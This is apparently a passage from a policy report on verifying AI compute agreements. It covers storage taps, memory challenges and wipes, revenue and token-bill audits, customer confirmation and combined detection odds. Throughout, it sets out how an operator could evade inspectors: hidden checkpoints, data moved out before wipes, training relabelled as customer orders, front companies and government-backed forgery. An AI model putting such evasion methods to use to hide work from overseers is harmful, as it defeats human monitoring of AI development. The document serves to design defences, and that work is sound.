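An operator with something to hide would save checkpoints less often than every hour. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, cites Meta's 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 chips. At that rate, the 2,160 GPUs in 30 racks would fail about once a day, so the prohibited run, which takes 32 hours, has about one chance in four of finishing without a failure. Saving every eight hours would limit the loss from a failure to eight hours of work and would write only about 340 terabytes in total. Compression would reduce that total further. *BitSnap* (2025) reports reducing model states by a factor of 16 and optimizer states by a factor of two, which would shrink an 84-terabyte checkpoint to about 37 terabytes.

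Missing checkpoint writes are poor evidence that nobody is training, because the run might not need disks at all. Han and colleagues' system frequently saves small updates in the memory of the same server and of a neighbor in the same rack. It sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often, to protect against the rare loss of a whole rack. Lucid's figures imply that each rack has about 17 terabytes of ordinary memory beyond what is on the GPUs, so 30 racks could hold six full checkpoints. Han and colleagues tested only models of up to 40 billion parameters on 16 GPUs, but a cheat could accept a rougher version and some risk of having to start the run over.

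### Storage records and who controls them

A tap on the links between servers and storage would give the most informative record, and the inspector could control the tap. If it also recorded commitments, the inspector could pick a random stretch of supposed context and have the declared model recompute it from the conversation. A checkpoint passed off as context would not match the recomputed data.

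Storage traffic is difficult to tap because it moves so fast. On the Aurora supercomputer, storage servers took in a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under ten seconds, at nearly a terabyte a second, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that taps on such links would have to sample the light passing through the fiber instead of capturing everything, and Amodo is still testing whether optical splitters work at these speeds. A tap on the storage network also misses traffic to drives inside the servers. The memory maker Micron (2026) says that saving a checkpoint to local drives takes one or two seconds, and recommends copying only some checkpoints elsewhere.

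The manufacturer's firmware on each drive counts the total data written to that drive. An inspector would normally read this wear counter through the operator's server, which could alter the value. Inspectors could instead remove a sample of drives and read them on their own equipment. They would still have to trust the firmware, and the total would not show what the data was.

Drive wear also limits how much writing an operator can plausibly explain as saved context. *SARIA* assumes drives rated for one full write a day over five years, or 1,825 full writes. Lucid's serving rack has only 4 terabytes of fast storage. If it saved the context of every output token at 50 kilobytes each, it would write 5 gigabytes a second and use up the drives' rated life in 17 days, so an operator with such racks could not credibly explain heavy writing this way. Racks with a hundred times as much storage could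 sustain the same rate for years, which is a reason for an agreement to limit how much storage a serving rack may contain.

Such a limit depends on an inventory of drives and memory modules. Inspectors can count them during a visit, but the operator could change the equipment unnoticed afterwards unless cameras or seals cover the racks. Suppliers' purchase records could reveal equipment missing from the inventory, but not what a drive was used for, because the same products suit both training and serving. For example, StorageReview reports that one storage system led the benchmark's categories for both large checkpoints and key-value data, the form in which context is saved.

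Unlike a drive, memory keeps no lasting record of its activity. GPUs report how much memory is in use, but the operator could forge that figure and the GPU's other readings. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, proposes an open-source chip beneath the GPU's memory stacks that would monitor the data going in and out and certify snapshots of it. That would require new hardware, so it would not help with chips already installed.

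### Challenging and wiping memory

An inspector can test memory directly instead of trusting a counter. In a memory challenge, the inspector asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the answers. Data in a GPU's own memory comes back faster than data fetched from elsewhere. If random numbers fill the whole memory and the machine can return any of them in time, the memory has no room for anything else.

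Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried this on an H100. They placed a 60-gigabyte block of random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable moments, requested a calculation that had to read from scattered locations in the block. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's ordinary memory. When they also ran a model with 72 billion parameters, part of the block no longer fitted on the GPU, and the delay revealed this. The test used little power and hardly slowed other work, but it occupied most of the memory that serving would need.

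A slow answer shows only that something else filled the memory, which could be a model being served as usual. The researchers did not measure error rates. They also acknowledge that another GPU of the same type might answer in place of the one under test. A data center is full of such GPUs, so an inspector would have to challenge all of them together or cut the connections between them.

The method suits racks that the operator calls idle, since random data there displaces no customers. *notes on software based compute usage verification* develops the theory of such "memory exhaustion" protocols, which aim to make any other computation detectable, but it does not yet cover communication between several GPUs. At the worked site, this would directly test for added training, because 30 idle racks should be able to stay full of random numbers for as long as the inspector likes.

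Racks that serve customers can't stay full, so inspectors would have to interrupt them for a wipe. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how this works:

1. The inspector sends a short random seed, and the machine computes a long series of hashes from it, each depending on earlier ones.
2. The machine fills its memory with the hashes that would take longest to recompute.
3. The inspector asks for randomly chosen hashes, with a deadline too short for recomputing them.

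Amodo assumed a round trip of one millisecond for the deadline. Its processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the design requires at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild any stored one. In an early configuration, filling 130 gibibytes would have taken 61 hours, because the machine had to compute about 2,000 hashes for each one it kept. Dividing the memory into small independent pieces made filling it far faster. Based on tests on a server with H200s, Amodo estimates that filling one tray of a current Nvidia rack would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. It has demonstrated a complete wipe only on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached drive.

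Disk speed limits how quickly a tray can be wiped. Amodo's test drive, advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, and at that speed a tray with 15 terabytes would need more than 24 hours. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3 percent of a site's serving time, but a 24-hour wipe would leave none. Writing to many drives in parallel might help. Amodo is also considering data centers that keep storage apart from the computing trays.

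A wipe has to cover every device at once, or the operator can move data from one to the next. Amodo expects to leave less than a gibibyte unwiped, too little for a large checkpoint but enough for a small LoRA adapter, and has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes the erasure protocol Amodo uses. Its proof of security against a machine with an outside accomplice assumes that the link between them is relatively slow, but links inside a data center are very fast. The system overview's author knows of no demonstration that network timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

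### What an operator would have to move before a wipe

After a wipe, the racks would reload only approved weights. An operator in the middle of a training run would have to send its 84 terabytes of data out past the network taps before the wipe and bring them back afterward. The outward transfer alone would take 27 days if the data were disguised as ordinary packaged replies from 30 racks, at 36 megabytes a second, or 31 hours if disguised as replies streamed one token at a time. For a model with 671 billion parameters, these times fall to three days and 3.5 hours, respectively. A daily wipe would stop the larger run but might only slow the smaller one, unless inspectors also replayed samples of the traffic. With weekly wipes, the 32-hour run could finish between wipes, and only the final weights would have to leave.

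Wiping could thus expose or obstruct replaced training, which storage totals alone would probably not reveal if the operator claimed to save a lot of context. It would not help against relabelled training. The ten million worked solutions in the earlier example need no optimizer state or checkpoints, and at 1,000 tokens each they take up only 40 gigabytes. An operator could also report its own development work as a customer's fine-tuning job, which would explain the optimizer state and checkpoints.

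## Comparing token counts with revenue, bills and customer accounts

An operator that reports its own development work as a customer's job must name a customer, and customers normally pay. Banks, card companies and tax offices keep their own records of those payments. Inspectors could compare the operator's reported token count with the money it received and the accounts that sent the requests. This comparison matters most for relabelled training, because this cheating can leave traffic, power and replay results looking normal.

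### The commercial balance

The tokens a site serves fall into four groups:

tokens served = paid + free + bundled + internal use

Free tokens go to people who use a service without paying. Bundled tokens come with another product, such as an assistant built into office software. Internal use covers the operator's own staff and programs. Only the paid group brings in money directly:

revenue = paid tokens × average price after discounts

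Suppose the site in the worked example charges $10 per million output tokens, an illustrative price that also covers reading the prompts. If it sold all 8.64×10¹¹ tokens, it would earn about $8.6 million a day. If the operator trains on 30 of the 100 racks but reports sales as if all 100 were serving customers, someone has to pay about $2.6 million a day for tokens that those 30 racks didn't produce.

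The value of the tokens a hidden run displaces depends on the run's size, not its speed. The prohibited 10²⁴ operations take 30 racks 32 hours, or one rack 40 days. Either way, the run displaces about 350 billion tokens with a list price of $3.5 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, and $3.5 million is 0.03 percent of that.

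The operator could also fund the purchases itself by lending $3.5 million to a friendly company, which would spend it on tokens that nobody needs. The loan would come back as revenue, so the scheme would cost little beyond taxes and fees. But it would leave evidence, because the company would need a bank account, a source of funds and a believable reason to buy so much text.

Comparing token counts with revenue does little to detect added training, because an operator that truthfully reports 7 million tokens a second also receives the right amount of money for them. An inspector could ask why the operator leaves 30 racks idle when they could earn $2.6 million a day, but weak demand would be a reasonable answer.

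### Why honest revenue varies so much

Revenue per token depends heavily on who the customers are. Suppose that at honest sites, customers pay for 50 to 80 percent of the tokens, at an average price of $5 to $10 per million after discounts. A site reporting 10 million tokens a second could then take in between $2.2 million and $6.9 million a day. An operator that really serves 7 million tokens a second, sells 80 percent of them at $8 per million and invents the other 3 million would take in $3.9 million a day, well inside that range. It could report the invented tokens as free use, which requires no matching payments. Free accounts are easy to create in bulk unless each one requires proof that a real person is behind it.

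Subscriptions further weaken the relation between token counts and revenue because the customer pays a fixed fee for a variable number of tokens. If two subscribers each pay $20 a month, and one uses 200,000 tokens while the other uses 20 million, the operator earns $100 per million tokens from the first and $1 from the second.

An operator could also use discounts to make a false count match its revenue exactly. It could add three invented tokens to every seven real ones on its customers' bills, and cut the price from $10 to $7 per million tokens. Customers would pay the same as before and have little reason to complain. The invented tokens would have to be a kind customers can't see, such as hidden reasoning tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial providers already include these in their bills.

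The accounting method can change the revenue figure without any change in the service. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, was $70 billion, but the company's own method gave $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the gap to sales through partners. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's.

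The $20 billion difference is 29 percent of the larger figure, almost the same as the false share at the site in the worked example. An inspector who used one company's revenue per token to judge another could therefore miss the entire deception or wrongly accuse an honest company. Inspectors would do better to start from what the final customer paid and work back through each partner's cut.

An AI company's suppliers can also be its investors and customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply computing to Anthropic, have invested in it and use its models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of mostly non-voting stock held primarily by strategic business partners. These ties are legal and disclosed, but if a supplier invests a billion dollars in an AI company, receives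 most of it back as payment for computing, and then buys tokens, the payment for tokens is weak evidence of independent demand. The inspector would have to find out whether the supplier used the tokens.

Inspectors could narrow the range by balancing each group of tokens separately. For customers who pay by the token, each invoice should match the token count times the contract price to the cent. Most of the uncertainty would then lie in subscriptions and in free, bundled and internal use. An agreement could limit how much of a site's output falls into these groups, although a low limit would hurt companies that offer a large free service.

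### What each financial record adds

| Record | Who keeps it | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Operator and customer | Tokens and price for each account | The operator writes them |
| Bank and payment-processor data | Banks and card companies | Who paid, how much and when | The payment doesn't show what it bought |
| Customers' usage logs | Customers | Requests sent and answers received | An accomplice can keep matching logs |
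| Tax filings | Tax authority | Total sales declared | The operator prepares them, often months later |
| Audited accounts | Operator, checked by an auditor | Total revenue under accounting rules | They rarely show individual sites or tokens |
| Billed accelerator-hours | Cloud provider | Chips rented, and for how long | They don't show what the chips did |

Invoices are the natural starting point because they connect tokens to money, but they need support from a record the operator doesn't control. Bank data can confirm the payments. Invoices and payments will not match day by day, since some customers buy credits in advance and others pay a month or two late. An inspector would have to follow each account over time and check that the credits bought, minus tokens used at the contract price, equal the credits left.

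Customers' logs can link the invoice back to the network traffic. A business that sends requests by software can record the time of each request and the lengths of the prompt and answer. If a network tap recorded commitments to the same requests, the inspector could check that the billed text matches what crossed the boundary.

Tax filings and audited accounts make false sales figures harder to sustain, but they are too coarse to reveal a 32-hour run. An operator that reports false sales for years must either include them in its tax returns and show them to its auditor, or keep two sets of figures that an inspector could compare.

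### Accelerator-hours billed by a cloud provider

Many AI companies rent their chips, so the chips' owners have records too. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators because they already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. They thought providers could probably use this data to recognize large training runs and estimate their size. Learning more, such as what data a customer trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data.

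Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn the idea into an auditing procedure. They designed it for a possible US rule limiting how much computing foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers. The provider collects its allocation logs and billing records, and calculates for each customer:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

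If the provider can't measure the utilization of its accelerators (AI chips such as GPUs), it can estimate the operations from the accelerator-hours it billed and a standard utilization figure, or from power readings. It then adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the total accelerator-hours it billed. Twice a year, it sends the results to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor.

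As in other compute accounting, the result depends on utilization. If the provider assumes 20 percent utilization and the customer achieves 40 percent, the provider will estimate a run of 10²⁴ operations (the draft agreement's limit) at half its actual size.

The billing comparison can catch an innocent omission, such as a job that never reached the customer's total. It is much weaker against a dishonest provider, because the provider keeps the logs, writes the bills and does the comparison. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their mechanisms rely to some degree on documents from the party being checked. They rate this audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated actor has ways to evade it. One way is to split a job among several cloud providers, so they recommend that providers share information about customers.

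The bill is more useful when the AI company makes the false claim and the cloud provider is independent of that company. An inspector could then compare the rented hours with the reported tokens. At full output, the worked site produces 5 million tokens per GPU-hour. Its 7,200 GPUs provide 172,800 GPU-hours a day, and a reported rate of 7 million tokens a second accounts for about 121,000 of them. The other 52,000 need an explanation because they are a large share of the roughly 69,000 that the prohibited run takes.

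The explanation might be that the chips were idle. Tully reports that 70 percent of Anthropic's infrastructure deals by value are non-cancellable, so the company must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it. A bill for reserved chips may therefore be the same in a busy month as in a quiet one. Anthropic also plans to lease dedicated data centers. If it pays a fixed rent for a whole building, the bill may not include hourly records, and inspectors would need the building's job logs or power readings instead.

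An AI company that owns its data centers might claim that it has no customer to report. Heim and colleagues wrote that companies should not be able to avoid the rules by calling their use internal or failing to identify themselves as a customer. Under that principle, a company's research department would need an account with recorded hours, like an outside customer.

### Reinforcement learning reported as serving

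In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model does the same computation to write these attempts as it does to answer customers.

Writing the attempts can take up much of the run. By the estimates for the worked site, a rack writes 100,000 tokens a second but could train on about 120,000 a second at 40 percent of its peak speed. Writing would therefore take slightly more than half of the chips' time if the training used every attempt, and more if it discarded the less useful ones.

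An operator could generate training attempts at a monitored site, report them as a customer's order, and update the model's weights elsewhere. Traffic, power and replay checks would all match the report, because the declared model did generate the text.

Reinforcement learning normally updates the weights many times and uses each new version to write the next attempts. Those attempts would no longer match a replay with the approved weights. To pass replay, the operator could have the original model write all the attempts in advance, though this would probably make the training less effective, or seek approval for the new versions as routine updates.

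No outside customer wanted the text, and the sums involved can be small. The ten million worked mathematics solutions in the earlier example come to 10 billion tokens, which the site in the worked example could generate in 17 minutes and sell for $100,000. The draft agreement forbids training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations. If that limit includes the operations used to generate attempts, a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token would reach it after about 125 billion tokens. The site could generate them in three and a half hours, for a bill of $1.25 million.

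A subsidiary of the operator could place the order and pay the invoice, and a bank would confirm the payment. Consolidated accounts might expose this, because they treat a group of companies as a single business and leave out sales between its members. The operator's invoices would therefore add up to $1.25 million more than the revenue in the group's accounts. The difference wouldn't be visible in the total, so an inspector would find it only by matching the invoices with the accounts in detail. The operator could avoid this difference by using a company that it influences but doesn't own.

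The operator could instead admit that no customer placed the order and call the job internal use. This may be legitimate, since AI companies use their own models to write software, check answers and test safety. Inspectors could require the operator to register each large internal job with a named project and a stated purpose, and could examine a sample of the text. The payment records would show that a job had no outside customer, but deciding whether it was forbidden would take other evidence.

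Genuine customers also buy text to train models. A software company might order the same ten million solutions to train a small model that the agreement permits. The order, payment and company would all be real, but the inspector would still have to find out whether the text later reached the operator's research staff.

### How much computing serves customers

If inspectors knew what share of computing honest companies devote to customers, they could look for companies whose share differs. Recent financial filings give only a rough idea of this share. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, but that total combines spending on answering customers and developing new models.

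Revenue is not enough to work out how a company divides its computing spending between serving customers and everything else. If an honest company spends between 25 and 40 cents on computing to serve customers for each dollar of sales, Anthropic would have spent between $2.9 billion and $4.6 billion on serving, given revenue of $11.6 billion. That would leave between $1.0 billion and $2.7 billion for everything else, or 17 to 48 percent of its total computing spending. These cost figures are illustrative, but even this fairly narrow assumption leaves a wide range.

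The ratio of revenue to computing costs also changes quickly. Anthropic earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives half-year revenue of $16.286 billion, which would put the first quarter of 2026 at about $1.40 if both reports define computing costs in the same way. Better prices, busier chips or a smaller share of computing for research could each have raised the ratio. Secretly moving computing from customers to research would lower it, but so would a price cut. An inspector therefore couldn't use last year's ratio to judge this year's operation.

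### Auditing token bills

Customers have their own reason to check token counts, because a provider that charges by the token earns more if it overstates them. Researchers have been developing ways to audit these bills since 2025. An operator hiding training that it ran in place of inference would also overstate its token counts, so some of these audit methods could help inspectors.

Even visible text has no single correct token count. A model could write the word "Morocco" as one token or as three shorter ones, and the customer would see the same word. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a test for a provider that reports the longer version. The auditor sends a series of prompts and compares the reported number of tokens in each answer with an estimate of how many the model would use on average for that text.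 The difference, E, averages zero if the provider is honest. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λE)

Here λ sets how much each answer affects the score. The score rises over time if the provider is dishonest but does not tend to grow if it is honest. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of ever falsely accusing an honest provider below 5 percent. If each answer raised the score by 5 percent, the auditor would flag the provider after 62 answers. In experiments with several open models, the test detected the misreporting after fewer than about 70 answers.

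The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, so the provider must serve an open model or give the auditor access. The test also assumes the provider reports the visible text correctly and falsifies only its division into tokens. It can't detect invented requests, and a provider that recognized the auditor's account could count honestly for that account alone.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses bills in which one customer request leads to many model calls. A customer may hire an agent that makes calls through a broker, which chooses among several AI providers. The broker could list one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. Each receipt would pass an individual check, and the total would match the receipts listed.

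The TokenProv system gives every call its own identifier. The agent software and the broker both sign the record when a call passes between them, and the broker and the provider do the same at the next step. An auditor requires exactly one receipt for each call that a provider accepted. If the broker omits a call, anyone who kept a copy of the call's signed record can expose the omission by submitting it. Each receipt lists newly processed, cached, reasoning and output tokens separately, and the two sides fix the pricing rule before the call runs.

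Inspectors could use the same approach to stop an operator from counting one answer many times, which ordinary replay does not detect. The receipts would also give inspectors the separate count of cached tokens they need to judge how busy the chips were. In tests by Du and colleagues, the version using signed provider receipts ran at 94 to 107 percent of normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. Stronger versions use a protected area of a processor or a cryptographic proof to show that the reported usage came from the recorded computation. The provider can postpone the proof until an audit, which cut the time spent during an eight-call test from 1.2 seconds to less than 9 milliseconds. The auditor also rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat with validly signed records.

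TokenProv is designed to protect customers from dishonest companies, so its threat model covers attackers who control the agent software, the broker and the providers, but not the customer. When an operator falsely claims to be serving customers, the customer may be its accomplice. An accomplice can sign an order for text it doesn't want, and every signature and receipt will be valid. TokenProv would show that the call took place and that the bill was correct, but not that the customer was independent of the operator.

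Hoque and colleagues conclude that honest billing for hidden reasoning tokens requires evidence the provider doesn't control, such as proof from a protected processor or a rerun by an outside party. An inspector can therefore use a customer's agreement with an invoice to confirm the payment and the visible text, but not the number of hidden tokens.

### Asking customers to confirm

Inspectors could choose accounts at random and ask the customers whether they placed the orders on the operator's list. As with replay, they should sample by token, so that an account's chance of being chosen is proportional to its reported tokens. If false customers accounted for 30 percent of the reported tokens, ten draws would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one.

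An inspector who draws a false customer still has to recognize it. A customer that doesn't exist won't answer, but someone could forge the confirmation, and an accomplice will give the expected answers. If the inspector recognizes only one false customer in five, a 97 percent chance of detecting at least one takes 57 draws instead of ten. Background checks could improve those odds. Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing a customer's declared use of computing with its line of business, so that a small biology laboratory with an enormous bill would stand out. They suggest that auditors with local knowledge obtain the business records, because customers could falsify documents they submit themselves. They rate this check as not very effective on its own, since a well-prepared front company would have a suitable line of business.

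It would be hard to set up enough front companies for a long deception. False sales of $2.6 million a day come to about $950 million a year, or 9,500 customers spending $100,000 each. Anthropic has 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 a year, according to Tully. Covering a single prohibited run would take the yearly spending of only 35 such customers, or one larger order. New large customers would not be suspicious in themselves, because Anthropic had only 950 customers of this size in September 2025 and has added thousands since.

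Confirmation works best if inspectors can connect a customer's orders to a particular site and day. The $3.5 million run is 30 percent of the example site's reported output while it lasts, but only 0.03 percent of a quarter's revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. Inspectors sampling from the whole quarter's sales would need about 10,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding one false order. But customers usually can't tell which building served them. Anthropic, for example, uses software that distributes work among chips and cloud providers. To link an order to a site, inspectors would need request identifiers that appear in both the customer's log and the traffic the tap recorded.

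Customers lose some privacy in these comparisons. A list of accounts and token counts could reveal that a drug company is expanding its research or that a foreign ministry depends on a particular model. The timing of the requests could show when a project began. The text itself may contain trade secrets or medical details, which customers would especially not want a rival government's inspectors to read.

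Inspectors could begin without the text. The operator would give them a list of commitments to account records, without customer names. The inspectors would choose a few, and an auditor acceptable to both sides would then learn those customers' names, contact them and report only whether the orders, payments and approximate token counts matched. The auditor would ask about purpose only for large orders, and would request samples of the text only when another check had failed. Customers would have to agree to this in their contracts. Some might choose a provider outside the agreement instead, which would make the remaining records less complete.

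Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting checks on cloud customers to those who use more than a set amount of computing. The same limit here would spare most individual users, but it would give an operator a reason to split one false order among thousands of small accounts. Inspectors would then have to look for groups of accounts with the same payment source or similar requests, which means collecting some information about people under no suspicion.

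## How many independent records a cheater would have to forge

An operator's accounts, traffic and power readings can all match each other and still support a false claim. The number of records the operator would have to falsify depends on what it is hiding. Hiding added training may require no forged records, and hiding relabelled training may require only a cooperative customer. Hiding replaced training requires false traffic, false token counts and false customers, and replay could still expose it.

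### What each false claim requires

The table applies the earlier comparisons to the worked site. In the first two cases, 30 of the 100 racks are training, but the operator reports them as idle in the first (added) and as serving customers in the second (replaced). In the third case, the operator records text for a successor model as a customer's order.

| Record | Added training | Replaced training | Relabelled training |
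|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of outside traffic | Agrees | Agrees only if the operator sends cover traffic | Agrees if the text leaves the site |
| Reported token count | Agrees | Operator has to falsify it | Agrees |
| Committed traffic, checked by replay | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Total electricity | Too high, but perhaps within tolerance | Agrees with the false token count | Agrees |
| Timing of power draw | May disagree | May disagree | Agrees |
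| Memory and storage | Disagrees if inspectors challenge the idle racks | May disagree if inspectors wipe the racks | Agrees |
| Invoices and payments | Agree | Operator has to falsify them or report the tokens as free | Agree if an accomplice pays |
| Customer accounts | Agree | Operator has to falsify them | Operator has to hide who wanted the text, or why |

An operator that runs training in place of the inference it reports needs the most false records, but one program could write the token counts, accounts and invoices together. The difficulty therefore depends less on the number of files than on how many separate parties the operator would have to win over and how many instruments it would have to defeat. To pass off 3 million invented tokens a second as sales, it would need a bank's help or a large group of accomplices to pay the invoices. It would also have to defeat the network tap,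 because it can't rewrite commitments that the inspector already holds.

A cheater who relabels training has to lie about only one fact. If inspectors believe the customer, nothing else in the table contradicts the lie, and adding more meters would not help.

### Why added training needs so little forgery

An operator that adds training can report its tokens, traffic and revenue truthfully. Its only false statement is that 30 racks are idle. It may not have to put that in writing if inspectors never ask for a log of each rack. The power meter can be accurate too. Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of a chip's capacity within the tolerance, without tampering with the energy reading.

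For added training, the tightest tolerance therefore matters more than the number of records. Suppose seven hidden racks could run within the tolerance of the energy comparison, ten within that of the night-time power reading, and all 30 within that of the storage comparison. The operator can then train on at most seven racks without failing a check. Adding ten more comparisons as loose as the storage one would not lower that limit. A memory challenge that kept the idle racks full of random numbers could lower it to nearly zero.

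An operator with several sites could divert a little computing power from each. One rack draws 120 kilowatts, or 1.4 percent of the 8.4 megawatts that 70 serving racks use, and no published method predicts a site's energy use that closely. Ten racks, one at each of ten sites, could finish the prohibited run in about four days if the operator could connect them without the taps revealing it. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that small violations in declared and undeclared work could add up to a large one. They suggest setting the threshold for each kind of work at half the amount that would matter. With ten sites, inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained energy across all of them.

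### Who makes each record

| Record | Who makes it | Who could alter it | Still independent if the government helps the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters, job logs, token counts | Operator | Operator | No |
| Invoices and audited accounts | Operator, with an auditor checking totals | Operator, if it deceives or recruits the auditor | No |
| Electricity bills | Domestic utility | Utility | No |
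| Domestic bank and tax records | Banks and the tax office | Banks and the tax office | No |
| Domestic customers' logs | Customers | Customers | No |
| Foreign customers' logs and payments | Customers and their banks | Customers who are accomplices | Mostly |
| Foreign carriers' traffic records | Network companies abroad | Those companies | Yes, for traffic that crosses the border |
| Power and heat readings | Inspector's sensors | Anyone who can reach the sensors or bypass them | Yes, if guards protect them |
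| Traffic commitments | Inspector's tap | Nobody after delivery, but an untapped cable would leave gaps | Yes, if every cable passes through a tap |

A company acting alone controls few of these records. It would need help from people at several other organizations to make its electricity bill, its payments and its customers' logs match a false token count. Those organizations would gain nothing from the deception and could face prosecution for it.

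### When the government helps

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* plans for a harder case, in which a government works with all its domestic companies to deceive the inspectors. The government could tell the utility what to put on the bill, the bank which payments to confirm and the tax office which return to accept. Five matching documents would then be worth no more than one, and they may mislead an inspector who counts them as five separate confirmations.

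The inspector's own meters and taps would still be independent. According to the system overview, an attacker would gain little by switching them off, because the inspector would notice that the commitments had stopped. The attacker would have to make the devices send false data that held up in later checks, and could practice in secret on copies of the equipment, attacking the real devices only once the method was reliable. To make this harder, the overview recommends building each tap from several simple devices with different supply chains and comparing their outputs. The comparison fails if the devices share a weakness. Similarly, if one team guards both the power meter and the network tap, bribing that team could compromise both.

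Foreign customers can confirm only their own orders. If they account for 40 percent of the 10 million tokens a second that the site reports, their logs would support 4 million, and the other 6 million would rest on domestic records. The operator could place all 3 million invented tokens among those 6 million, and every foreign customer would truthfully confirm its purchases. If foreign customers accounted for 80 percent, only 2 million tokens would rest on domestic records, so the operator would have to invent foreign demand for at least 1 million. A government could set up companies abroad for this, but their banks and tax offices would be outside its control. A foreign network carrier could confirm how much traffic crossed the border, but that total would include any cover traffic.

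No government can change how much heat a megawatt of computing produces or how many operations a chip can do in an hour. If water cools the site in the worked example and warms by 10°C on the way through, removing 12 megawatts of heat takes about 290 liters a second. An inspector could therefore check the electricity reading with a flow meter and two thermometers. An error of half a degree in the measured temperature difference would change the result by 0.6 megawatts, enough to power five racks.

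The people involved are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues list who would know about undeclared work in a known data center: the researchers who do it or who alter permitted work to cover it, the officials who order it, the staff who run the cluster, and anyone who defeats the monitoring devices. Forging records involves more people, such as bank staff and the managers of false customers. If each person had a 1 percent chance a year of telling inspectors, a secret shared by 50 people would have about a 40 percent chance of coming out within a year, and one shared by 200 people about 87 percent. These figures assume that each person acts independently, but fear of the same security service may keep everyone quiet. Still, inspectors have a reason to demand many records even when one government controls them all, since each forgery may need another person to keep the secret. Added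 training needs the fewest such people.

### Combining the chances of detection

Suppose several checks all bear on the same violation, and check number i detects it with probability dᵢ. If the misses are independent, the operator escapes only when every check misses, so the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

If three independent checks each detect a violation 60 percent of the time, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, so at least one detects it 93.6 percent of the time.

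The misses are independent only if defeating one check makes it no easier to defeat another. If there is a 20 percent chance that one party controls all three records and makes them agree with the false claim, the chance of detection falls from 93.6 percent to about 75 percent (0.8 × 93.6). A fourth check that works 60 percent of the time would raise the total only to 78 percent if it were under the same control, and no number of such checks could raise it above 80. The same check outside that party's control would raise the total to 90 percent. Even an outside check that worked only 30 percent of the time would raise it to 82 percent, so a weak independent check can help more than a strong one under common control.

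The 75 percent figure reflects the inspector's uncertainty about whether the government is helping the operator, but the operator probably knows. An operator with government help can cheat with no risk from these three checks, while one without it faces a 93.6 percent risk of being caught and may decide to stay honest. If operators without help do stay honest, those who cheat will mostly have help, and the three checks will catch far fewer than 75 percent of them.

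Checks can also fail together even if nobody controls them all. The comparison of monthly electricity and the comparison of night-time power with traffic both depend on an estimate of energy per token. If the operator misleads inspectors about its batch sizes, that estimate becomes less accurate, and so do both comparisons. Inspectors who treated the two comparisons as independent would overestimate their chance of detecting the violation.

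The formula also assumes that the operator has already chosen how to cheat. Suppose the checks catch replaced training 94 percent of the time, added training 60 percent and relabelled training 20 percent. An operator free to choose will relabel, so the system will catch it only 20 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues argue that verification systems in general are about as strong as their weakest part, because a sensible cheat looks for that part. Another check on replaced training would add no protection until inspectors had improved the detection of relabelled training.

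### Consistency over time

An operator can easily match a single monthly total by adjusting one number at the end. Hourly records for a 30-day month have to agree in all 720 hours. Software can write 720 consistent entries as easily as one, so the difficulty comes mainly from events that the operator doesn't control.

For example, if a cable failure cuts the site off from its customers for an hour, requests stop and an honest site's power should fall toward its idle level, except for what stored bulk jobs use. Racks that are secretly training will keep drawing power. Public holidays and failures at large customers provide similar tests. Inspectors could also create a test by sending a burst of requests from ordinary accounts, though the burst would have to be large enough to show up in the power reading.

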